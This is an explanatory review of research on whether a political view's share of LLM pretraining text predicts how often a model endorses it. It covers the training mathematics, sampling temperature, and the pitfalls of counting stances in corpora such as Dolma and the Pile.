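# Does the Frequency of a Viewpoint in Pretraining Text Predict Whether a Language Model Endorses It?

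## What does it mean for the frequency of a view to predict its endorsement?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It learns to do this from more web pages, books, scientific papers, and forum threads than anyone could read. Some political and social views appear in that text far more often than others, and on many issues most of the texts that take a side take the same one. Chatbots' answers often favor one side too, and an obvious guess is that they do so because the training text does. That guess can mean several things, and good evidence for one may be poor evidence for another, so testing it requires defining some terms first.

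### Pretraining, base models and post-training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the model the opening of a document from the corpus. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This repeats over trillions of tokens, and nobody labels the opinions in the text as sound or unsound. The result is a base model, which continues whatever document it receives. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the base model to an author. The base model needs some model of Barack Obama to continue one of his speeches well, and some model of the people quarrelling on a web forum to continue their quarrel.

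Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example dialogues (supervised fine-tuning) and then on preferences between better and worse answers. This stage uses far less text than pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent open model pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the smaller version of that model, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) lists a pretraining corpus of about 4 terabytes and two post-training sets totaling less than 4 gigabytes.

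Comparing the views in a corpus with the views of a model requires access to both, and usually only the model is available. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* that many commercial developers disclose almost nothing about their training text, sometimes not even its size. Developers who release their models for download often withhold the text too, which according to *OLMo* (2024) has made it hard to study how data shape a model's abilities and limits. A direct test therefore has to use the few model families whose training text is public, and the most relevant studies rely on three of them.

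The Allen Institute for AI trains its OLMo models on Dolma. The first version of this corpus holds three trillion tokens of English web pages, papers, code, public-domain books, social media and encyclopedias (*Dolma*, 2024). Of the models Xu and colleagues examined, only the OLMo models were paired with the exact corpus they had trained on. For Meta's Llama 3, the researchers had to use a public substitute.

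Pythia is a suite of language models built for research, with no assistant version. The models were trained on the Pile, a collection of English text from 22 sources (*Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*, 2024). Every model processed its training data in the same order, and *Pythia* (2023) presents the suite as a tool for studying the effects of term frequency, among other things.

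Falcon, from the Technology Innovation Institute, fits less well. Its main corpus, RefinedWeb, made up 76% of the planned mixture for the first Falcon models (*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, 2023), and the public release is a random extract of 600 billion tokens from about 5,000 billion (*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, 2023). A random extract is enough to estimate what fraction of texts holds a view. The other quarter of the mixture is a bigger concern, because the fraction may be different there.

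Ceron and colleagues compared model versions with between 7 and 12 billion parameters, so their findings apply to the much larger commercial systems only by inference.

### Viewpoint share and endorsement rate

The viewpoint share is the fraction of texts on a given side, among the texts that take a side at all. Ceron and colleagues supply a convenient real case. They drew some 194,000 English documents from RefinedWeb and had a classifier look for support of, or opposition to, "restrictive financial policy", by which they mean budget cuts, debt reduction and restraint in spending. It found 287 documents in favour and 689 against, so the viewpoint share of the opposing side is 689 out of 976, or 71%. The remaining documents, more than 99% of the sample, drop out of the calculation. (The same study reports its results as a score, supporters minus opponents divided by the sum of the two, which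 here comes to −0.41. Adding one and halving turns the score back into the share of supporters, 29%.)

The matching quantity for the model is its endorsement rate, the fraction of its answers, over many prompts and samples, that support the view. Researchers ask repeatedly because one answer cannot show a rate and small changes in wording can flip an answer. For each of 32 US Supreme Court cases, Xu and colleagues wrote six versions of the question and drew five answers to each. Ceron and colleagues drew 2,160 answers for every political statement they tested. Both set the sampling temperature to 1, so the program drew each token with the probability the model gave it. If the program always chose the most likely answer, a view with a 70% probability would have a 100% endorsement rate, even if the model's probabilities matched the corpus.

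The viewpoint share excludes neutral texts, but the endorsement rate includes refusals and evasions in its denominator, so comparing the two can mislead. For example, a model might oppose budget cuts in 42% of its responses, support them in 18% and decline to answer in the other 40%. Its endorsement rate for opposition is 42%, which looks far below a viewpoint share of 70%. But opposition makes up 70% of the responses that take a side. Anyone comparing the two measures has to specify whether the endorsement figure includes responses that take no side.

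### Whose view is it?

A model can write a sentence in favour of budget cuts without endorsing them. It may be summarising the case for austerity, quoting a finance minister, or answering as a fiscal conservative as instructed. The endorsement rate excludes these cases and counts only the model's answers to plain questions, such as whether the government should cut spending, asked without an assigned persona.

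It is fairly natural to speak of an assistant endorsing a view. Marks and colleagues treat the Assistant as one of many characters the model can simulate, the one that post-training has refined, and people mean its answers when they ask what a chatbot "thinks". A base model has no such default character. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) even denies that a base model has any "true authentic voice". If that is right, a base model's endorsement rate measures which speakers a bare question elicits, and how often. The rate is still usable, but it depends heavily on how the question is presented.

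Answers given in an assigned role are also hard to classify. *ANIMASK* (2026) replayed frozen scenes from simulated stories with and without the character's persona to isolate the persona's effect. When the choices differed, the model was more cautious without the persona. When the persona called for crossing a line, the character did so at four in five decision points. The experiment tested conduct in stories, not political opinion, but it gives a reason to exclude role-played answers from the count, because they mix the role with the model's own tendencies in proportions that are hard to know beforehand.

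The distinction applies to the texts as well. A news report that quotes a senator on the deficit may take no side itself, and Ceron and colleagues told their classifier to label a text neutral when it discusses an issue without a clear position. But pretraining fits the model to the senator's quoted words just as it does to the reporter's. So the viewpoint share that researchers compute leaves out some of the opinionated sentences that the model learned from.

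### The possible relations

Suppose that, in a corpus, 70% of the texts that take a side on budget cuts oppose them, roughly the share in RefinedWeb, and that every answer from the model takes a side. The table gives how often the model would endorse opposition under each relation researchers might find, with two other viewpoint shares for comparison. The numbers are invented. "Amplified" squares the odds (7 to 3 becomes 49 to 9) and "dampened" takes their square root, though other formulas would also work.

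| Relation | Share 55% | Share 70% | Share 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 55% | 70% | 90% |
| Amplified | 60% | 84% | 99% |
| Dampened | 53% | 60% | 75% |
| Threshold at two thirds | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| Depends on number: few texts | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Depends on number: many texts | 55% | 70% | 90% |
| None | 40% | 40% | 40% |

A simple reading of the training objective suggests that a base model will show proportional inheritance, the first row. This is not the same as neutrality, since a model that opposes budget cuts in 70 answers out of 100 is still lopsided, though no more so than its training text. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) makes the same point about classifiers. A model with zero amplification adds nothing to the bias in its data, but that bias may still be large.

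The word "amplification" comes from that line of work. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, define it as the tendency of models to amplify the biases in their training data, and credit the first measure of it to a 2017 paper by Zhao and colleagues. For opinions, amplification has to mean that the model's answers are further from an even split than the texts are, on the same side. If 70% of texts oppose the cuts, 84% opposition in the model's answers is amplification, and if 30% oppose them, 16% is. Averaging raw differences over many issues can hide this, because a rise on one issue cancels a fall on another even when both have become more extreme.

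If there is a threshold, a view's share of the text hardly affects the model's answers until it passes some level, after which the model endorses the view nearly every time. At a share of 70%, this pattern is almost impossible to distinguish from strong amplification, since the endorsement rate is near its maximum in both cases. Telling them apart requires issues with other shares, such as 55%, where the threshold model is still evenly split. We can't determine which row of the table applies from a single issue, which is a good reason to distrust arguments from one striking example.

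Perhaps the share of texts that hold a view matters less than their number. Seven hundred texts against three hundred might be too few to affect a model trained on trillions of tokens, while seven million against three million would be enough. The sample that Ceron and colleagues took from the Pile offers a way to test this. In it, 73% of the 1,424 texts with a position on restrictive financial policy oppose it, and 75% of the 3,584 texts with a position on "liberal society" (civil rights, gender equality and the like) support it. The shares are nearly equal, so if the number of texts matters, a model trained on the Pile should favor the majority view more reliably on liberal society than on financial policy.

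The last row is the null case, in which the endorsement rate is the same whatever the corpus contains. Post-training could cause this by fixing the model's answer to a question. The fixed rate can still match the corpus by accident, as it would for this corpus and issue if it were 70% instead of 40%.

### Correlation, causation and equality of size

"Frequency predicts endorsement" can mean that the two are correlated across issues, so that views with a larger share of the corpus also have a higher endorsement rate. Most studies of finished models report this kind of correlation. Ceron and colleagues found a high average correlation of 0.88 over eight policy issues, where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising line. But to tell whether a skew in the corpus grows or shrinks in the model, one also needs the line's slope and position, which the correlation doesn't provide. Imagine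 three issues on which the shares of a left-leaning view are 30%, 50% and 70%, and a model whose endorsement rates for it are 60%, 65% and 70%. The correlation is 1, yet only the third issue shows proportional inheritance, and on the first the model usually endorses a view found in only a minority of its texts.

A stronger claim is that changing a view's share of the pretraining text would change how often the model endorses it. A correlation across issues leaves this open, partly because large corpora resemble one another. Stances correlate at 0.96 on average between the four pretraining corpora that Ceron and colleagues compared, so a model will tend to agree with corpora that had no part in its training. Xu and colleagues found a significant correlation between Dolma and GPT-4o, whose training text OpenAI has not disclosed. A model's opinions could also come from post-training. Olmo 3's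 post-training texts lean the same way as its pretraining corpus, but more strongly, with about six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the fine-tuning set and fewer than two in the corpus. Ceron and colleagues call their correlations "associative rather than causal".

The direct solution would be to train two models from scratch on corpora that differ only in the share of one view. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors and cost about $2.75 million, and the experiment needs at least two such runs. Researchers have mostly used cheaper substitutes, especially continued pretraining, in which they train a finished model on more text with a known slant. These experiments can show that text changes a model's opinions, but it is less certain whether text has the same effect when it appears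 in the middle of the first few trillion tokens of training.

A view's frequency can affect its endorsement rate without changing it by the same amount. For example, raising a view's share of the texts from 50% to 70% might raise its endorsement rate only from 50% to 55%. People who describe a model as a mirror of the internet are claiming that the endorsement rate equals the frequency, usually based on correlational evidence.

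A study of gender and occupation, where counting is easier than with opinions, shows that one of these claims can be true when another is false. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, counted male and female words near the names of 220 occupations in a sample of Dolma, then in texts that OLMo 7B wrote about the same occupations. The gender split was on average 25 percentage points away from even in Dolma and 35 points away in the base model's output, although the two correlated strongly across occupations. The assistant version, which had to be prompted with questions instead of unfinished sentences, averaged 25 points, the same as Dolma. Despite the matching average, its correlation with Dolma was moderate at best, and it over-represented women in most occupations, whereas Dolma tied all but 28 of the 220 more closely to men.

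## Why would training make a model repeat views in proportion to their frequency?

In the occupation study, OLMo's base model wrote more one-sided text than its corpus contained. This is a little surprising because the mathematics of pretraining predicts that the two will match. But the predicted match is narrower than each viewpoint appearing as often in the model's text as in the corpus, and it depends on conditions that real training runs only partly meet.

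### The loss is lowest when the model matches the corpus

Take a corpus in which the question "Should the government cut spending?" always comes before one of two tokens, "Yes" or "No". "Yes" follows in a fraction p of cases and "No" in the remaining 1 − p. The model gives "Yes" a probability q. Its loss on each text is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a confident mistake costs a lot and a confident success almost nothing. The average loss over the corpus, known as the cross-entropy, is

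L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q). It is zero only when p(1 − q) = (1 − p)q, which simplifies to q = p. The curve bends upward everywhere, so this point is the minimum. With p = 0.7 and natural logarithms, the loss is 0.61 at q = 0.7, 0.69 at q = 0.5, 0.76 at q = 0.9 and 1.39 at q = 0.99. Always predicting the majority view is therefore a bad strategy under this objective, although it would give the most correct guesses.

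Each "Yes" text raises the model's log-odds for "Yes" in proportion to 1 − q, where q is the probability the model gives to "Yes", and each "No" text lowers them in proportion to q. Suppose seven of every ten texts are "Yes" texts and q has drifted up to 0.9. The seven "Yes" texts then raise the log-odds by 0.1 each, 0.7 in all, and the three "No" texts lower them by 0.9 each, 2.7 in all, so q falls. The updates balance at q = 0.7, where the "No" texts are fewer but each has a larger effect, so three times 0.7 offsets seven times 0.3.

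The same is true of longer answers. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a model reaches the lowest possible loss when its probabilities for entire continuations match their frequencies in the corpus.

No real model copies the training distribution perfectly, because that would take a prohibitive amount of data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and also shows why an imperfect model might still get its proportions roughly right. One simple way to adjust a model is to multiply the probability of every response above some threshold by a common factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to one. At s = 1, where the model is unchanged, the size of the slope of the loss equals the gap between the total probability the model gives the responses above the threshold and their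 total probability in the training text. If there is a gap, some small change in s lowers the loss, and training ought to find such a simple adjustment. This guarantee is weak, however, because a model that gives every string the same probability also has no gap.

Opinions need a stronger argument, because one view can be worded in countless ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) group answers by meaning and extend the argument to these groups. They conjecture that pretraining gets the proportions between meanings right when the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how its answers will divide among them. This condition probably holds for a one-line opinion but not for a conclusion that depends on pages of reasoning.

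### The relevant share is the share in context

In the example above, every answer followed the same question, so the model had only one set of shares to match. A real corpus has many contexts, and in each one the model is trained to match each view's share of the continuations of similar contexts.

Suppose three quarters of the texts on a proposal are forum posts, 80% of them in favor, and one quarter are reference texts, 40% of them in favor. The viewpoint share is then 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%. If the style of a prompt identifies the genre, a model with the lowest possible loss supports the proposal in 40% of its answers when asked in the style of an encyclopedia, and should support it in 80% when asked in forum slang. If the wording leaves the two genres equally likely, the share of answers in favor is 60%. It should be 70% only if the prompt leaves the genre mix as it is in the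 corpus.

A model that reproduced this corpus perfectly would endorse the view 40% of the time when asked in formal prose and 80% of the time when asked in the style of a forum post, while the overall count is 70%. A researcher who compared only the formal result with the overall count could easily conclude that the model had reversed the majority view of its training text, and one who used only the forum result could conclude that it had amplified that view. Proportional inheritance follows from the training objective only if the test questions resemble a fair sample of the contexts in which the corpus takes sides.

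A fifty-word prompt has usually appeared in the corpus once or never. If it has appeared once, each possible continuation has a literal share of 0% or 100%. The model therefore has to pool similar contexts, and the derivation doesn't specify which similarities count. Two models trained on the same corpus could give different answers to the same question because one pooled by genre and the other by topic.

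Experiments on words show that models first learn how often each word appears overall, then how often it appears in a given context. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) found that early in training, a model's output closely matches overall word frequencies regardless of context. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found the same early stage in all four models it examined. Their predictions then diverged from these frequencies as the models learned other information.

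Finished models keep the overall frequencies as something to fall back on. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, looked at the final layer, which turns a model's internal state into scores for the possible next tokens. In Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models with 0.4 to 405 billion parameters, they found one direction in that layer that reproduces corpus token frequencies fairly accurately. They could then split every prediction into two parts:

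P(token | context) ∝ f(token)^λ × C(token)

Here f is the token's overall frequency, C is the contribution of the context, and λ measures how strongly frequency affects the prediction, with full weight at λ = 1 and none at λ = 0. Across 200 Wikipedia passages, λ started high and fell quickly as the text went on. It stayed high when Liu and colleagues shuffled the tokens and jumped back up when they spliced in a passage from another article, so the decline came from information in the context, not its length. Larger models generally ended up with a lower λ. In Llama-3.1-70B it fell below zero, meaning this component suppressed common tokens. The frequencies came from a public version of the Pile, which is close to Pythia's training text but only a proxy for that of the other models. Tokens are not views, but if views behave similarly, a view's overall share of the training text should matter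 less for larger models and more detailed prompts.

*Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (Başar, Matusevych and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models distinguish the meanings of "may" and "must". In published samples of mostly written American English, "may" expresses likelihood 83% of the time and permission 17%, while "must" expresses obligation 84% of the time and inference 16%. The researchers checked which meaning a model's internal representation of the word was closer to. In sentences without context, GPT-2 favored the more common meaning. It was right on 99% of the "may" sentences about likelihood but 26% of those about permission, and on 99% of the "must" sentences about obligation but 8% of those about inference. When a preceding sentence made the meaning clear, it was right at least 95% of the time for all four meanings. Pythia's results were similar. Because these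 figures are accuracies rather than probabilities, they can't show whether a model's preference is proportional to frequency. Başar and colleagues also did not count how often each meaning appears in the models' own training text. On a small set of sentences recorded from parents and children, GPT-2 did not favor the common meaning of "may".

### Temperature and greedy decoding

Even if a model's probabilities match the corpus, its answers can appear in different proportions, depending on how tokens are sampled. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. If two one-token answers have probabilities of 60% and 40%, sampling at T = 0.5 squares both, and the split becomes about 69 to 31 after rescaling. Greedy decoding, the limit as T approaches zero, always picks the most likely token, so it would give the 60% answer every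 time.

| Temperature | Model's probability 60% | Model's probability 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 99% |
| Greedy | 100% | 100% |

Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 reproduces the "amplified" row in the table of possible relations, and a temperature of 2 reproduces the "dampened" row. An endorsement rate measured at T = 0.5 will therefore show amplification even if the model's probabilities have none.

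The formula applies to answers of a single token. In longer answers, the program applies the temperature at every token, so the result also depends on how many ways there are to word each view. Suppose that at T = 1, 60% of a model's answers support a proposal, divided equally among the openings "Yes", "Absolutely" and "Definitely", and the 40% that oppose it all begin with "No". "No" is the most likely opening, so greedy decoding always selects it and every answer opposes the proposal. At T = 0.5, the three supporting openings have a combined weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, against 0.4² = 0.16 for "No", and support falls from 60% to 43%.

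Long answers also drift from the training distribution. During training the model predicts the next token of human text, but when it writes, its own tokens become the context, and a slightly odd one can lead to contexts that were rare in training. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared base models' uncertainty per token as they wrote with their loss on human text, two quantities that should be equal in a well-calibrated model. Uncertainty rose well above the loss as the text grew longer, and on encyclopedia articles and stories bigger models were hardly better. At the rate of improvement they consider typical for text, cutting the error tenfold would take ten billion times more data. They measured uncertainty, not stance, but a one-word answer probably reflects a view's share of the corpus more closely than the fifth paragraph of an essay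 does. The usual remedies are to lower the temperature or drop unlikely tokens. Cao and colleagues treat both as improving quality by reducing diversity, which for opinions could mean losing minority views.

### When the prediction fails

The derivation assumed that the model could set q freely in every context, but a model with too little capacity can't. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind", but it can use only "out of", so it gets at least half of these completions wrong. In the same way, a model that couldn't tell reference prose from forum prose would support the earlier proposal 70% of the time in both, and so match the overall share.

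Limited capacity can also leave some material almost entirely unlearned. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and tested whether models could recall the details. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the mixture and about 80% of the details when they made up 40%. More training barely helped. At a 20% share, a 70-million-parameter model had trained on each biography some 3,000 times and still scored near zero. Gu and colleagues argue that a model with limited capacity uses it where it lowers the loss most, and that below a critical share, learning the biographies lowers the loss less than using the same capacity for the web text. The critical share falls as models grow.

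This looks like the threshold relation, but a threshold probably matters less for opinions. The biographies were 320,000 or more sets of unrelated facts, whereas "most people here oppose budget cuts" is a single pattern that takes little room to store. A threshold is more plausible for the distinctive positions of a small community, which a model might replace with the general opinion.

Even large models have trouble with rare views, because a few texts are a poor basis for estimating a share. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate for arbitrary facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, a base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Opinions are less arbitrary, so a model trained on almost no text about one tariff can draw on text about others, but its answer then reflects how common each view is in the text about those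 other tariffs. There may also be a systematic bias. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) reports that models trained on artificial languages with known probabilities gave too little probability to sequences from the language, especially rare ones. If that carries over to views, a model would express a minority position less often than its training text does, which would amplify the majority view.

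Developers also change a view's share of the training text when they repeat some sources, because the training loss counts each repetition. If the developer in the forum example trains on the reference texts three times and the forum posts once, the two genres have equal weight, and the view's overall share drops from 70% to 60%. The model should still express the view 40% of the time when a question is clearly in reference style and 80% of the time when it is in forum style, so only its answers to prompts that leave the genre open should change. Developers commonly repeat dense, high-quality sources. Gu and colleagues note that Wikipedia supplies less than 0.1% of the tokens for OLMo 2, an earlier model in the OLMo series, and that developers often rephrase such material several times to get more use out of it. Anyone counting stances in the released corpus has to weight the texts as the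 training run did, or they will estimate the wrong share.

The order of the texts also matters. The formula averages over the whole corpus, but the algorithm works through it in batches, and each batch pulls the model toward its own proportions. If the reference texts all come last, the final updates pull the model's answers to ambiguous prompts toward 40%, with no forum posts left to pull them back. Cao and colleagues suspect that newer model families behave differently from older ones partly because their training ends with a stage of higher-quality, less diverse text. How far such a stage moves opinions depends on its length and the size of the updates, and the derivation does not quantify this effect.

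### How closely trained models reproduce corpus statistics

At the level of words, models' predictions match frequencies in text well, though far from completely. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports a consistent relationship between models' predictions and n-gram probabilities (how often a word follows the few words before it). After the earliest part of training, a weighted sum of three simple heuristics explained over half the variance in the predictions of every model tested.

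In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3.36 billion parameters from scratch on different web corpora, using the same recipe for each. They then gave the models multiple-choice tests, taking the option each model assigned the highest probability as its answer. For each pairing of corpus and test, they computed −Σ Q(w) log P(w), where P(w) is a word's frequency in the corpus and Q(w) is its frequency in the test. Lower values mean more similar vocabulary. For the largest models, they could correctly rank the three corpora by accuracy using this value alone on all eight tests they compared.

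Corpora differ in much besides vocabulary, so Kim and colleagues also made selections within a single corpus. They ranked its documents by how much each one brought the vocabulary closer to that of seven target tests, kept the top 80%, 60%, 40% or 20%, and trained a new model on 70 billion tokens of each selection. Accuracy on the seven targets rose almost linearly with similarity, by about 14 percentage points per bit, while four other tests showed no trend. So the choice of documents changes how probable a base model makes different text, in a predictable direction.

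This evidence applies only indirectly to opinions. The experiment measured test scores, not how often the models used each word, and selecting documents by vocabulary also selects them by topic and genre. The measure failed to rank the corpora on tests of grammar and arithmetic, which depend on how words combine. It probably can't distinguish viewpoints either, because an essay for budget cuts and an essay against them use mostly the same words.

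Whole answers are closer to what an endorsement rate measures. In Krestnikov's *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), small models were trained on mathematics problems that were each solved once correctly and once by a consistent false rule. The models gave the correct solution 43.5% to 48.8% of the probability, while pure frequency matching predicts 50%. Nakkiran and colleagues tested ordinary models on factual and mathematical questions in more than 650 evaluations. They drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and checked whether the most common answer was right as often as its share of the 50 implied. For base models that answered in a word or a sentence, accuracy nearly always matched that share, even in models under a billion parameters.

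The calibration result used correct answers as its standard, and most political questions don't have one. It is also an average over many questions, so opposite errors can cancel. Suppose a model supports one view 70% of the time on each of two issues, while those views' shares of the corpus are 90% and 50%. Averaged over both issues, the model is perfectly calibrated, but it understates the first view and overstates the second. Calibration makes large overall distortions less likely in a base model, but it doesn't mean the model repeats views in proportion to their frequency on any particular issue.

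A model's tendency to match the proportions in its training text doesn't reliably survive later training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning, which still minimizes cross-entropy, were better calibrated than the version that then went through preference training, whose objective no longer rewards matching a text's proportions.

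## How are viewpoints counted in training text and in model answers?

Comparing the viewpoints in a corpus with those in a model's answers requires measuring both, and an error in either measurement can be mistaken for a finding. If a count makes the corpus look more evenly split than it is, a model that reproduces the corpus exactly will seem to amplify its imbalance. Trillions of tokens are too many for people to read, so researchers select some documents and have a language model judge which side each one takes. Xu and colleagues selected documents by keyword, while Ceron and colleagues drew random samples.

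### Keyword searches

Xu and colleagues ran their searches with WIMBD, a set of tools from *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) by Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues. WIMBD searches an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word, so a user can combine several terms and retrieve the matching texts. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a tool for counting exact phrases. It sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows, which puts all occurrences of a phrase side by side, so the tool can count them by finding the first and the last. Its indexes cover about 5 trillion tokens, including Dolma and the Pile. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) cuts the index to less than half the size of the text, but makes finding documents that contain several phrases at once impractically slow.

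All these tools search for words, and a search for "gun control" returns both documents that support it and documents that oppose it, so researchers still need a way to judge each document's stance. Xu and colleagues searched Dolma for documents about each Supreme Court case, combining a few topic words with the names of the two parties. For *McDonald v. Chicago*, which concerned a city's handgun ban, the terms were "gun control", "government", "ban", "possession", "McDonald" and "Chicago". They found between 57 and 2,005 usable documents per case. Llama-3-70B then scored each document's support for an opinion from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly supportive), or marked it as unrelated. The researchers averaged the scores for each case and converted the average to a probability.

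That probability is not a viewpoint share. Suppose the conversion subtracts 1 from the average score and divides by 4. A corpus of 100 documents that all score 4 then gets 75%, and so does a corpus of 75 documents that score 5 and 25 that score 1, although the viewpoint share is 100% in the first and 75% in the second. A hundred documents that score 3 get 50%, even though none takes a side. The measure can show whether corpus and model scores rise and fall together across cases, but not whether the endorsement rate equals the viewpoint share.

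Llama's scores agreed fairly well with the human labels, with a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.68 (a correlation of 1 would mean that both put the documents in the same order). The sample was 80 documents according to the body of the paper, but 60 according to the appendix. The labels of two people who read the same 20 documents had a correlation of 0.76, so Llama did almost as well as a second person would have, though 20 documents are too few to be confident of this.

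Xu and colleagues also repeatedly recomputed the averages after dropping a random fifth of the documents and found little change, so the result doesn't depend on a handful of texts. This check doesn't test the choice of keywords, which worries me more than the scoring does, because the two sides of a dispute often use different words for the same thing. The keywords for one abortion case include "partial birth abortion", a phrase that opponents of the procedure favor, and those for a voting case include "ballot harvesting". The search could miss a text that defended the abortion procedure under its medical name.

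### Random samples

A random sample avoids this problem. Ceron and colleagues used reservoir sampling, which reads through a corpus once and gives every document the same chance of being chosen. They drew 500,000 documents from Dolma 3, the corpus for OLMo 3, and 200,000 from each of the other pretraining corpora. They left out the code and mathematics sections and discarded documents that weren't in English.

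Two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, then labeled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model labeled a document as leaning, that label was used. If the two models gave opposite leans, Gemma's label was used. GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether the leaning documents supported or opposed each of eight policies. The stance scores and viewpoint shares are calculated from counts of these labels.

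The drawback is that few of the documents express a relevant view. Fewer than 5% of the RefinedWeb documents leaned left or right, and only about one in nine of those took a side on restrictive financial policy.

To check the stance labels, two people labeled 200 Dolma documents on all eight policies. The table gives their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It also gives GPT-5.4-mini's precision (the share of its labels that were right) and recall (the share of true labels it found).

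| Policy | Kappa | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 0.89 | 79% | 85% |
| Restrictive migration policy | 0.80 | 86% | 99% |
| Liberal economic policy | 0.70 | 73% | 80% |
| Law and order | 0.66 | 69% | 79% |
| Expanded social welfare | 0.62 | 77% | 86% |
| Liberal society | 0.55 | 83% | 74% |
| Open foreign policy | 0.54 | 80% | 91% |
| Restrictive financial policy | 0.48 | 72% | 81% |

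People agreed least about restrictive financial policy, the issue for which the 71% opposition figure in RefinedWeb was calculated. If two careful readers often disagree about whether a text favors budget cuts, the share of such texts is more uncertain than the sampling error alone would indicate. The accuracy figures are also rough, because only 26 to 68 of the 200 documents were for or against any one policy.

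### How grading errors distort a share

Sorting documents into left, right and neutral introduces a more troublesome error, because it affects the two sides unequally. On 2,923 news articles that people had labeled, the classifiers correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and they often labeled the rest neutral.

If 6% of a corpus leans left and 4% leans right, the true ratio is 1.5. With those recall rates, the classifiers would find 0.59 × 6% = 3.5% on the left and 0.75 × 4% = 3.0% on the right, a ratio of about 1.2. The recall rates were closer together on the labeled Dolma documents, at 81% on the left and 89% on the right, which would reduce 1.5 to about 1.4. Correcting Dolma 3's measured ratio of 1.77 in the same way raises it to between 1.9 and 2.25. These calculations leave out neutral documents that the classifiers wrongly flagged.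 If those fall evenly on both sides, they pull the measured ratio even closer to 1.

The error also affects single issues, because only documents flagged as leaning are then classified by stance. If 60% of the texts on a policy take the left-wing side, the measured share at the recall rates for news is 54%, so a model that endorses that side in 60% of its answers would appear to amplify the majority. If 60% take the right-wing side instead, the measured share is 66%, and a model that endorses that side in 60% of its answers would appear to dampen the majority. In every pretraining corpus Ceron and colleagues examined, the majority view on all eight policies was left-wing, so the error makes amplification look more common than it is.

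They also estimated the skew from the documents' sources. Among documents from news outlets with a known lean, 80% to 86% came from left-leaning outlets, depending on the corpus. This supports the direction of the skew, but I wouldn't use it to measure its size, because 74 of the 94 outlets on their list count as left-leaning and they applied the check only to documents that the classifiers had already flagged. An outlet's lean is also a crude guide to any one article, but labeling articles this way is common. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) collected existing datasets for training such classifiers, and all but two took their labels from the outlet as a whole.

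### What a count of documents leaves out

Both studies count documents, but the pretraining loss is computed over tokens. If three 500-word posts favor a tariff and one 6,000-word essay opposes it, support for the tariff is 75% by document but 20% by word. The longest document Elazar and colleagues found in the Pile, an encyclopedia of the social sciences, has more than 28 million tokens, but it counts as one document, just as a short blog post does.

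Xu and colleagues kept only documents under 4,000 words because of limits on what Llama could read. Their handgun search matched 5,903 documents averaging 32,346 words, and they scored 1,570 averaging 2,380 words. They therefore scored 27% of the documents but only about 2% of the words. Many of the longest matches may barely mention handguns, so the share of relevant text lost is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Nobody has checked whether long texts lean the same way as short ones.

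A count must also include each document as many times as it was used in training, because corpora contain many duplicates. Elazar and colleagues found that duplicates make up more than 60% of the documents in the Pile, mostly because its makers deliberately repeated some sources, and about half of those in RedPajama, an open imitation of the corpus for Meta's first Llama models. Ceron and colleagues tested a Pythia model trained on the Pile with duplicates removed, so they sampled that version.

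A smaller discrepancy arises because training splits long documents into pieces. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) compared WIMBD's counts of documents in which two terms appear together with counts from actual training batches. The two correlated at 0.99, but WIMBD's counts were slightly high because the terms sometimes fell into different pieces and so did not appear together in training. This overcount seems harmless for counting viewpoints.

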